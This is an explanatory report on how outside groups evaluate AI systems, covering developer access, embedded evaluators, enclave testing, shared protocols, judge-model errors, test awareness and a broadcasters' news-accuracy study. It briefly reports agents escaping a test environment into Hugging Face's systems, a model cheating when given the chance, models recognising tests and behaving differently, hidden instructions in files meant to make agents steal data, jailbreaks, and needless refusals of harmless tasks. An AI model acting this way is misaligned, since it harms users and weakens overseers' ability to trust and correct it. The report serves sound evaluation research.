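A group that tests a public product without asking the developer can choose any product and publish what it likes. The developer gets no warning, so it can't prepare the system for the test. But the group can't examine anything the public product doesn't expose, and it may be unable to finish. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a team that sends hundreds of requests for fraudulent messages looks a lot like a fraudster. Transformer reports that OpenAI bans accounts that raise too many red flags and that Anthropic has begun to ask some users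 for proof of identity. Organisers should take legal advice before they start and plan for losing an account during the test.

Negotiated access goes deeper, but the developer sets conditions. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's own evaluations and safety claims "where appropriate". An evaluator who wants to investigate a different question may have to negotiate to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. MINT Research notes that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved.

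The main dispute is often over what evaluators may publish. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited the agency's earlier report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Those secrets can matter to a judgement of risk. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators request information in writing, with a reason for each request, that a company which objects offer an alternative, and that a neutral arbitrator decide if the two sides can't agree. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding evidence.

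For most public products, it makes sense to test first without warning the developer, then negotiate deeper access to explain any faults. If one member of a joint evaluation already has an agreement with the developer, the organiser should check that it lets the member share results with its partners.

### Minimum conditions for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, issued a standard in December 2025, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite it in arguing that developers currently withhold information about how they built a model and allow far too little time for testing, and that evaluators need access to a system's intermediate states.

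Developers and evaluators have since named conditions of their own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four that Anthropic set out in October 2026 for evaluators of the most advanced models:

- enough expertise to notice when a test fails, for example because the model only pretends to be aligned (to share its developer's aims);
- financial and operational independence from the company;
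- access that extends to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work;
- freedom to publish observations without prior restrictions.

METR had asked a day earlier for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Some of Anthropic's own arrangements don't meet the four conditions on its list. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. An organiser can use the conditions as a checklist, but should compare them with the signed agreement rather than the announcement.

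### Hiding the questions from the developer

An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API reveals the test questions to the developer. The developer could train the next model on them, which would make a later retest worthless. The evaluator could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but developers almost never share the weights of their most advanced models.

In August 2026, Google and AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, published a trial of another way to arrange access, which MINT Research describes. Google loaded the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose memory the operator can't read. AVERI loaded encrypted prompts from an unused reserve set belonging to MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. Both sides had to approve the code before anything ran, and the hardware produced evidence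 that the enclave was running that code. Either side could keep parts of its code secret, but those parts could use only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore AISI ran a separate evaluation in the same trial, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The design hides the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. This helps a joint group because members can test a later version with the same secret prompts and see whether a repair worked more generally.

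Testing a model in an enclave still requires some trust in Google. AVERI accepted that some of the company's code would remain closed to inspection, and Google's services sign and verify the evidence about what the enclave is running. The test also reveals little about the filters and tools in the public product unless the parties load those too. The method doesn't guarantee that results will be published. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

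The method adds less than 5% to the computing required, according to measurements by Nvidia, which makes the chips. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. Flash-Lite is a small model that fits on one chip, and the method's developers have not yet shown that it works for models that need many.

### Evaluators inside the developer

METR ran the first trial of embedded evaluation in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the work uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI was the second such trial.

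In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all developers of the most advanced models to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. The evaluators would check whether companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models were aligned. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing such access regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

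Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test its models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The agreement lets Accenture work for other developers and lets Anthropic bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

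Under Anthropic's October agreement with METR, six METR staff have company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Reuters describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar rights to publish, while those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations.

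OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Its stay will last six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

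Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners and the work's value but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

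The rule about conversations is a serious weakness, because an employee with bad news may not want the company to know who passed it on. The narrow scopes are easier to defend in a first trial, but they mean the four assessors will mostly examine different things. OpenAI's pilot therefore offers less cross-checking than readers might expect from its list of partners. METR is working inside both companies and could compare them if its two agreements allow it.

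An embedded team could also have helped with the GPT-5.5 problem, since people inside the company can see when the safeguards change, but only if they are there at the time. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

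## Agreeing on a common test and combining the results

Evaluators who test the same system can get different results, even when they have agreed on the general method. In the 2024 pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the US institute scored Llama 3.1 405B at 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the UK institute scored it at 94.8% and Singapore's at 89.9%. The Network reports that all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and that the US and Singapore used the same eight examples.

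The institutes compared logs and read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the number of reasoning tokens. If a limit cuts the model off mid-calculation, or a program can't parse the form of an answer, the model gets no credit for a problem it could solve. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

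Singapore first recorded wrong answers on 10.1% of the problems, but on 3.8% after the correction, so more than half of the failures it had counted came from the test set-up. On a safety test, a similar error could lead evaluators to accuse a developer of a fault its system doesn't have.

If all three institutes had set the same short limit, their scores would probably have matched, and the comparison wouldn't have revealed the error.

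### Nine steps, in order

Suppose five institutes want to know how often an AI assistant helps people write scam messages in five languages. The steps below, taken in order, should catch most such problems before the full run.

1. Fix the question. "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague to test, but the institutes can measure how often it writes a usable scam message for someone with an ordinary account. France's institute, in guidance that UK AISI summarises, advises evaluators to decide first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it.
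2. Choose the tasks. Each institute can propose scams that are common in its own country. The set also needs harmless requests, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning, or an assistant that refuses everything will get a perfect score. Keep some tasks for trials, some for the real run and some unused for a later retest.
3. Write the scoring rules, with examples of borderline answers. The rules should say what to do with an answer that gives a warning and then half a scam, and with gibberish, blank answers and crashes.
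4. Run a small shared trial in two parts. First, all five institutes score the same 50 saved answers. Then they all put the same 50 requests to the assistant and score the new answers.
5. Compare the logs, including those of institutes whose scores agree. If the institutes scored the saved answers differently, the rules or the scoring software need work. If they differ only on the new answers, the likely causes are their settings, their accounts or chance.
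6. Freeze the protocol. Write down the version, tasks, rules, number of runs and method of analysis, and don't change them after this point.
7. Run the full test.
8. Score the answers without seeing the other institutes' scores.
9. Reconcile the results. Correct only mistakes that someone can demonstrate, apply each correction to every institute's results, and keep the original scores on record.

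Organisers who skip the trial and the freeze to save time will probably lose that time later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members agreed on all the prompts for the second exercise's cybersecurity tests before they started, which made the review faster than in the pilot.

The freeze also limits a bias in the last step. People tend to look hardest for errors in results they didn't expect, so a group that keeps adjusting its methods until the scores agree can end up agreeing on a wrong score.

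### What to standardise and what to leave open

In a best-practice document completed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who want to compare results to always use the same scoring criteria and graders. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on their purpose. They should keep prompts constant when comparing two versions of a product, but let each evaluator look for the prompts that work best when measuring the most a model can do, because a poor prompt reveals little about the model's limits.

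The table applies this rule to the main parts of a joint test.

| Part of the test | Same for everyone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, answer key and treatment of crashes | Yes | Otherwise a gap may come from the marking |
| System version, type of account and safeguards | Yes | Otherwise members are testing different systems |
| Prompts and settings, for comparing versions or languages | Yes | The comparison depends on them |
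| Prompts and tools, for finding the most a system can do | No, but set a common budget | Different evaluators find different ways to get good performance |
| Attacks on safeguards | No | A second attacker may find what the first one missed |
| Tasks about local laws, products or scams | No, but add them to a common set | A literal translation may test nothing |

A group can combine the two approaches by having each member run a common core of tasks under fixed settings and a second part in its own way. Members can compare their results on the core to check whether their equipment and marking agree, and use the second part to look for faults that the common test misses.

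The document also explains how to avoid tuning prompts to the tasks used for the final score. Evaluators should explore with two to five tasks, adjust their prompts on about 70–80% of the rest, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These percentages would be a poor choice for a small test. The Network's third exercise had 156 tasks in each language, so only about 40 would remain for the final score, and a pass rate of 40% on 40 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more.

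It recommends recording the prompts, answers and settings, along with any automated scoring, the hosting company and the version of the test code. Evaluators should also compare scores from a small early run with the developer's published scores. Hosting companies sometimes serve a compressed or misconfigured copy of a model, and an unexpectedly low score may be the only sign of this.

The guidance covers automated tests that use existing question sets, mostly to measure what language models can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. Its general advice is good, but anyone organising an evaluation of a deployed assistant will have to write much of the protocol themselves.

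### Averaging three scores

The pilot also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test in which some questions have no answer in the text. This time, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the choice of prompt affected the results. The F1 score, out of 100, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gave.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
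|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The mean is 77.8, and the scores lie 4.5 points below it, 0.3 below and 4.9 above. The squares of these differences add up to about 44.3. Dividing by two (one less than the number of evaluators) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. This between-evaluator variation, the difference in results that arises because different organisations ran the test, is more than ten times the error that either the UK or the US institute stated for its own score.

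The stated errors describe how much a score might change if the same institute repeated the test in the same way. They don't include the effect of another institute's choices. If someone took them as standard errors, assumed a similar one for Singapore and combined the three, the average would seem accurate to within 0.4 points, which is far too optimistic.

A better calculation uses the variation between the institutes. The usual 95% margin for an average is t × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of evaluators and t is a multiplier. The multiplier is larger for small groups because a few results give only a rough estimate of the true spread. For three evaluators, t is 4.3, so the margin is 4.3 × 4.7 / 1.73, or about 11.7 points, and the interval runs from 66 to almost 90. Ten evaluators with the same spread would have a margin of about 3.4 points.

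Even this interval is hard to interpret, because it treats the three scores as random draws from a population of similar tests. The UK and Singapore set-ups differed mainly in the four worked examples, and their scores differ by 4.2 points. The UK and US set-ups differed in the reasoning and the instructions, and their scores differ by 9.4 points. Much of the spread is therefore probably due to the prompts. The mean of 77.8 doesn't describe any test that was run, and readers would learn more from the three scores with their settings. The US score is the best evidence of what the model can do with careful prompting, while the UK score is better evidence of how it handles a plain question.

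Each institute could have run all three prompts to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the institute. That would have meant nine runs instead of three, which is feasible for a short public test. If the scores varied by prompt but hardly at all by institute, the group could stop worrying about differences in the institutes' software.

### The same test in ten languages

For the second exercise, the Network chose prompts on five kinds of harm and translated them from English into nine languages. Vij and colleagues list 251 attempts to jailbreak a model, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages had only part of the set. A third model scored the answers as the judge model, and native speakers then marked them too. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. Where the two verdicts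 differed, the published rates use the human one.

On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English overall, and all stayed within about 10–15% of it. But in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, with an acceptability rate about 8% lower for one model and about 14% lower for the other.

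Differences between languages could come from the reviewers rather than the models. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, but most languages had few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The group tried three runs in English and two in Japanese, found them consistent enough, and reported a single run for each language.

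Translating a shared prompt can change what it tests. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada, so a request that would have been a violation elsewhere was legal there. Scoring rules can also fail when the language changes. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which can seem rude, so a rule that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals.

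The second exercise also covered cybersecurity. The UK institute tested Mistral Large with about 800 samples from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and about 130,000 from a set that France had built. Japan and South Korea supplied translations so members could check whether language affected the model's hacking ability.

### Testing agents

In the third exercise's strand on fraud and leaks, two agents used simulated tools to work through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent had to refuse. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the rest, the user meant no harm, but the request was vague or risky. For example, the user might ask the agent to send information to someone whose name matched several contacts,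 and a careful agent would ask which one.

Seah and colleagues report pass rates of about 33–57% across the languages for the first agent (mean about 46%) and about 14–35% for the second (mean about 23%). These rates are much lower than the acceptability rates in the second exercise, but the models and tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse models behave as agents.

Defining failure is a bigger difficulty. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful task, refused a harmless one or, in the vague tasks, couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't execute them, partly due to faults in the tools and translations. It would therefore be wrong to tell the second agent's developer that the agent had behaved dangerously 77% of the time. A joint evaluation should give separate rates for harmful actions, needless refusals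 and technical failures, since developers would fix each differently.

The results also come from a single run. With 156 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a 40% pass rate a margin of error of about eight points either way. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40%, but not for every model or risk, and the difference may be due to chance.

The cybersecurity strand was better designed to find the causes of differences. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the UK, EU and Australian institutes first tested two other models under identical settings, with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed some settings. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. This last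 result applies only to the models and tasks tested, and UK AISI warns that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models.

Both models also ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the bugs didn't necessarily cause the failures, but they may have lowered the scores. Organisers can reduce the effect of such bugs by having a person or a strong model try every task before the real run. They should remove any task that nobody can complete from every evaluator's results.

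### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models make large evaluations affordable, but they made many mistakes in the agentic exercise. On average, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%. Seah and colleagues report that these rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second. In the multilingual exercise, the judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%). The rate was 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

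These percentages are hard to assess without comparing them to a judge that gives every answer the same verdict. In the multilingual exercise, humans accepted about 79% of the two models' combined answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time, hardly worse than the real judge did in Japanese. In the agentic exercise, humans passed about 35% of the tasks, so a judge that failed everything would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. The real judges, at 23% and 28%, were only moderately better.

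The multilingual figures may also understate how often reviewers disagreed with the judge, because seeing its verdicts may have influenced them. After feedback from that exercise, Singapore moved the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet in the next one to avoid this.

In both exercises, the judges mostly erred by being too lenient. They tended to accept answers that began with a warning or a question and then partly complied with the harmful request. One judge wrote that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal. For Mandarin Chinese in the agentic exercise, however, both judges were stricter than the humans.

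Organisers could avoid some errors by not asking judges to decide things the organisers already know. In the agentic exercise, the organisers knew which tasks were malicious, but the instructions told the judges to decide this first. The judges then classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. France's institute wrote instructions that skipped this decision, but it tried them on a different model and only as a proof of concept, so we don't know how many errors they would have prevented.

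The direction of the errors matters because opposite errors partly cancel out in a pass rate. Suppose humans pass 55 of 156 tasks, or 35%, and a judge disagrees with them on 36 of the 156. If it wrongly passes 27 and wrongly fails 9, it will report a pass rate of 47%. A group can correct for this by having humans mark a random sample of the answers and adjusting the judge's overall rate by the average difference in the sample. The Network's best-practice document mentions prediction-powered inference, a formal version of this method.

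Correcting an automated judge's scores against a sample marked by humans works well only if the judge is already fairly good. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 answers and humans mark 200 of them. If the two disagree on 5%, the corrected pass rate has a margin of error of roughly four points. If they disagree on 23%, the margin is about seven points, the same as from the 200 human marks alone. A group whose judge disagrees with humans that often should spend its money on more reviewers, or use the judge only to choose which answers they read.

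Human reviewers need checking too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends human evaluation of at least a sample in every language, and a record of the reviewers' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. Two people should mark some of the answers independently. If they disagree on 15% of those answers, an LLM judge that disagrees with one of them on 15% may be doing as well as anyone could.

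### When agreement is weak evidence

A common protocol makes results easier to compare, but it also makes evaluators more likely to make the same mistakes. If they all use the same answer key and judge model, an error in either will skew every score in the same direction.

This raises the correlation r in the earlier formula for how many independent evaluators a group is equivalent to, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). If each evaluator's error has variance v, the average error of n evaluators has variance (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), and the average error of m independent evaluators has variance v / m. The formula comes from setting these variances equal and solving for m.

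With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, 22 evaluators are equivalent to about 3 independent ones (22 / 7.3). Eight evaluators with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 4.7, so a small group with more varied methods can provide better evidence than a large uniform one.

The spread of the scores won't reveal the problem, because a shared error moves all of them together. In the example with 22 evaluators, an interval calculated from the spread would be about a third as wide as it should be. In the extreme case, where all the evaluators make the same mistake and no others, their scores would match and the interval would have zero width.

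Evaluators can rarely measure r, but they can look for its causes. They should place little weight on agreement if the members used the same questions and the same software, if one member did all the scoring, or if members saw each other's results before settling their own. The pilot avoided one of these problems fairly well by using two testing programs, Inspect and Moonshot, since a fault in one would probably not have appeared in the other. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the main tests in every language with one program and one judge model, and the human reviewers were the main independent check.

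Agreement is much more convincing when evaluators reach the same finding by different methods. The US and UK institutes, for example, both broke through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, using partly different attacks. A group that can't run several full tests can still get some of this benefit if one member writes new tasks on the same question without seeing the common set.

### Reporting disagreement

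The report should show each evaluator's result next to any average, with the settings that produced it. A reader can then see whether one unusual result is pulling the average up or down. If the evaluators know why they disagree, they should say so, because different causes call for different treatment:

- Chance variation between repeated runs of the same test. Here an average with its margin of error is appropriate.
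- Different methods, as with the SQuAD prompts. The results answer different questions, so the report should present them separately.
- Real differences in the system between languages, countries or types of account. An overall rate can be misleading here, and the report should lead with the groups of users who get the worst results.
- Different views of what is harmful. The report should give the number of reviewers on each side and explain the minority's reasons.

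When one institute finds that something is possible, the others should try to reproduce the finding rather than average it with their own results. If one of three institutes finds a jailbreak that works and the other two find none, it makes no sense to report that the safeguards are two-thirds secure. If the other two can repeat the attack, the safeguards are vulnerable, however many earlier attempts failed.

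Large exercises can use a statistical model to separate the sources of variation. The cybersecurity strand of the third exercise used a hierarchical model called HiBayES, which accounts for repeated attempts at one task being more alike than attempts at different tasks. Because of this similarity, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks provide less information than single attempts at 400 tasks. The method can't detect a fault that all the tasks share, and UK AISI notes that the strand had limited statistical power and tested only two AI models.

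### Published tests and models that recognise a test

Sharing tasks increases the risk of contamination, where a model does well because it saw the questions or answers in training. OpenAI adds that a model may find them during the test, for example by browsing the web. The Network published the prompts from its multilingual exercise in a public code repository, so a better score on them would be weak evidence that a developer had fixed anything.

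A group of evaluators can split its tasks at random, publish half and keep the other half secret for the retest. Suppose a system fails 20% of each half at first. If it later fails 5% of the published half and 18% of the secret half, the developer has probably trained it on the published tasks or close copies, and users will notice little improvement.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. In the agentic exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one agent and five for the other. One agent made up a false identity, as the task required, but cautioned that people should use such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know whether it would have done the same for a real user.

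Developers have since reported that the problem is growing. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, describes how the company tests whether its models behave as intended. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the company's view that each generation is better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look planted. A new model may therefore detect that a test is artificial when the previous model did not, and get a different score even if both would treat real users in the same way.

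*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compares six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real situations. Infobae describes a test of whether agents respect warnings, which the researchers compared with anonymised records from Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only when someone is watching. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

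The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, and so had a reason to ignore the warning, succeeded in 22.8%. In a separate experiment, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The experiment is the stronger evidence, because the test cases and the real ones matched only roughly.

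A forum post from the same month seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model an easy opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. But the added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result may fit OpenAI's finding. The work covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

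Evaluators can't assume that recognising a test makes a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Counting the cases in which a model mentions being tested isn't enough, because it may notice without saying so. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

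A joint group has an advantage if its members build their test environments separately, because a model is less likely to recognise all of them, or to make the same wrong guess about their purpose, than it is with one shared environment. Members can also run some tasks twice, once with a line stating the true purpose and once without. If the results differ a lot, the group should publish both without claiming that either is the rate users will see.

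The best check is a comparison with real use, as in OpenAI's study. For a product such as Codex, the developer holds the usage records, so an outside group would have to rely on the developer to choose comparable cases. An embedded evaluator might be able to choose them independently if its agreement with the developer covers those records, though METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes customer data.

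## A full case: 22 broadcasters test four AI assistants

Evaluators can sometimes test a finished product without its developer's help. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put the same news questions to the free public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists marked the answers. The BBC led the study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025) presents the results.

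The BBC had already tried the method alone. In December 2024, its journalists asked the same four assistants 100 questions and found significant issues in 51% of the answers (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). Peter Archer, the BBC's programme director for generative AI, wanted to repeat the test with other newsrooms. He wondered whether the assistants would change over time, and whether newsrooms working in smaller languages would see the same problems or more (Borchardt, 2025, *Q&A with Peter Archer*). The second study showed that the problems weren't confined to the BBC or to English, but because of its design, it only partly answered Archer's two questions.

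### How the broadcasters ran the test

The organisers chose 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They preferred questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have material to draw on. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions, and four asked them in English. Finland's Yle used both Finnish and Swedish, so the 22 broadcasters collected 23 sets of answers, covering 14 languages and 18 countries. Some broadcasters added questions about local news, but the main results exclude these.

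Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites, but they lifted the blocks while collecting the answers, between 24 May and 10 June. Staff typed each question into a new chat and saved the text and links. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, the default models for free users at the time. Copilot and Perplexity didn't let free users choose a model, and BBC/EBU list their models only as the default.

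The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists then marked the answers, including 2,709 to the core questions. They assessed each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including whether direct quotes matched the source;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources supported the claims;
- a clear distinction between opinion and fact;
- editorialising, where the assistant added a judgement that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster;
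- enough context for a non-expert to understand the answer.

For each criterion, a journalist could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

Before starting, the journalists received written and video guidance with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Afterwards, each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue for evidence and correct classification, and the central team checked the data again. This probably removed many unfair marks. But apart from sourcing, BBC/EBU don't describe a similar check on answers that the journalists had passed, so any errors the journalists missed probably stayed in the data. They also don't say how often two journalists agreed about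 the same answer.

### What the journalists found

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including altered or invented quotes, affected 20%. An answer counted towards the 45% if it failed on any one criterion, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false.

The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. Some of the percentages are calculated from counts that BBC/EBU published.

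| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy, leaving quotes aside | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotes (share of answers that contained one) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, but the fewest serious factual errors, not counting errors in quotes. Its main fault was sourcing. About 42% of its answers had no link to a specific source, which counted as a significant issue even if the answer was correct. In 54%, it made a wrong or uncheckable claim about its sources, typically by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34%.

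The breakdown is more useful to the developers than the headline result because it suggests different repairs for different assistants. Google would need to fix Gemini's links and attributions. Microsoft's Copilot cited sources fairly well, but its short answers often left out context.

Many of the factual errors were easy to see. In late May, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added in the same answer that he had died on 21 April. The assistants did worst on changing figures and disputed claims. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

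The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) states that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time "regardless of language or territory". This overstates the evidence. A correct answer without a link counts toward the 45% but doesn't misrepresent the news, and the rate varied from place to place.

### Why the broadcasters' results differed

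The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% in one broadcaster's set to 67% in another's. For accuracy issues, the range was 8% to 40%. Each set contained only about 120 core answers, so chance alone could easily move a result nine points from the average, but it is very unlikely to have moved one by 20 points.

Language can't explain all of the variation either. Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, asked its questions in English, as the BBC did. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) puts DW's rate of significant issues at 53%, compared with 37% for the BBC, although the BBC's figure includes its local questions. The assistants may have handled the BBC's website better, or DW's journalists may have marked more strictly.

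BBC/EBU mention both kinds of explanation and warn that they didn't design the study to compare countries or languages. Having every broadcaster mark the same few dozen English answers would have helped to show how much of the spread came from the marking, but they describe only briefings and worked examples.

Their firmest finding about language is that answers with no links were significantly rarer in English than across all the languages together. A computer can count such answers, so the finding didn't depend on anyone's judgement. BBC/EBU suggest that the assistants may find English sources more easily because English dominates their training data, but didn't test this.

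### Did the assistants improve after the first study?

BBC/EBU compare the two rounds using only the BBC's answers, 362 from the first and 237 from the second. They include the BBC's local questions in the second set to get a larger sample. The first study's 51% is not comparable with the second's 45%, because the 45% also covers 21 other broadcasters.

In this comparison, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. If we treat the answers as independent, the 14-point drop has a margin of error of about eight points, so it probably isn't due to chance. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and serious lack of context fell from 22% to 13%. Major accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance.

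The assistants improved in different ways. Gemini's rate of major accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy. On sourcing, Gemini's rate stayed at about 47%, and the other three assistants' rates fell to between 10% and 15%. Gemini refused 12 questions in the first round and none in the second, so its accuracy improved even though it answered more questions.

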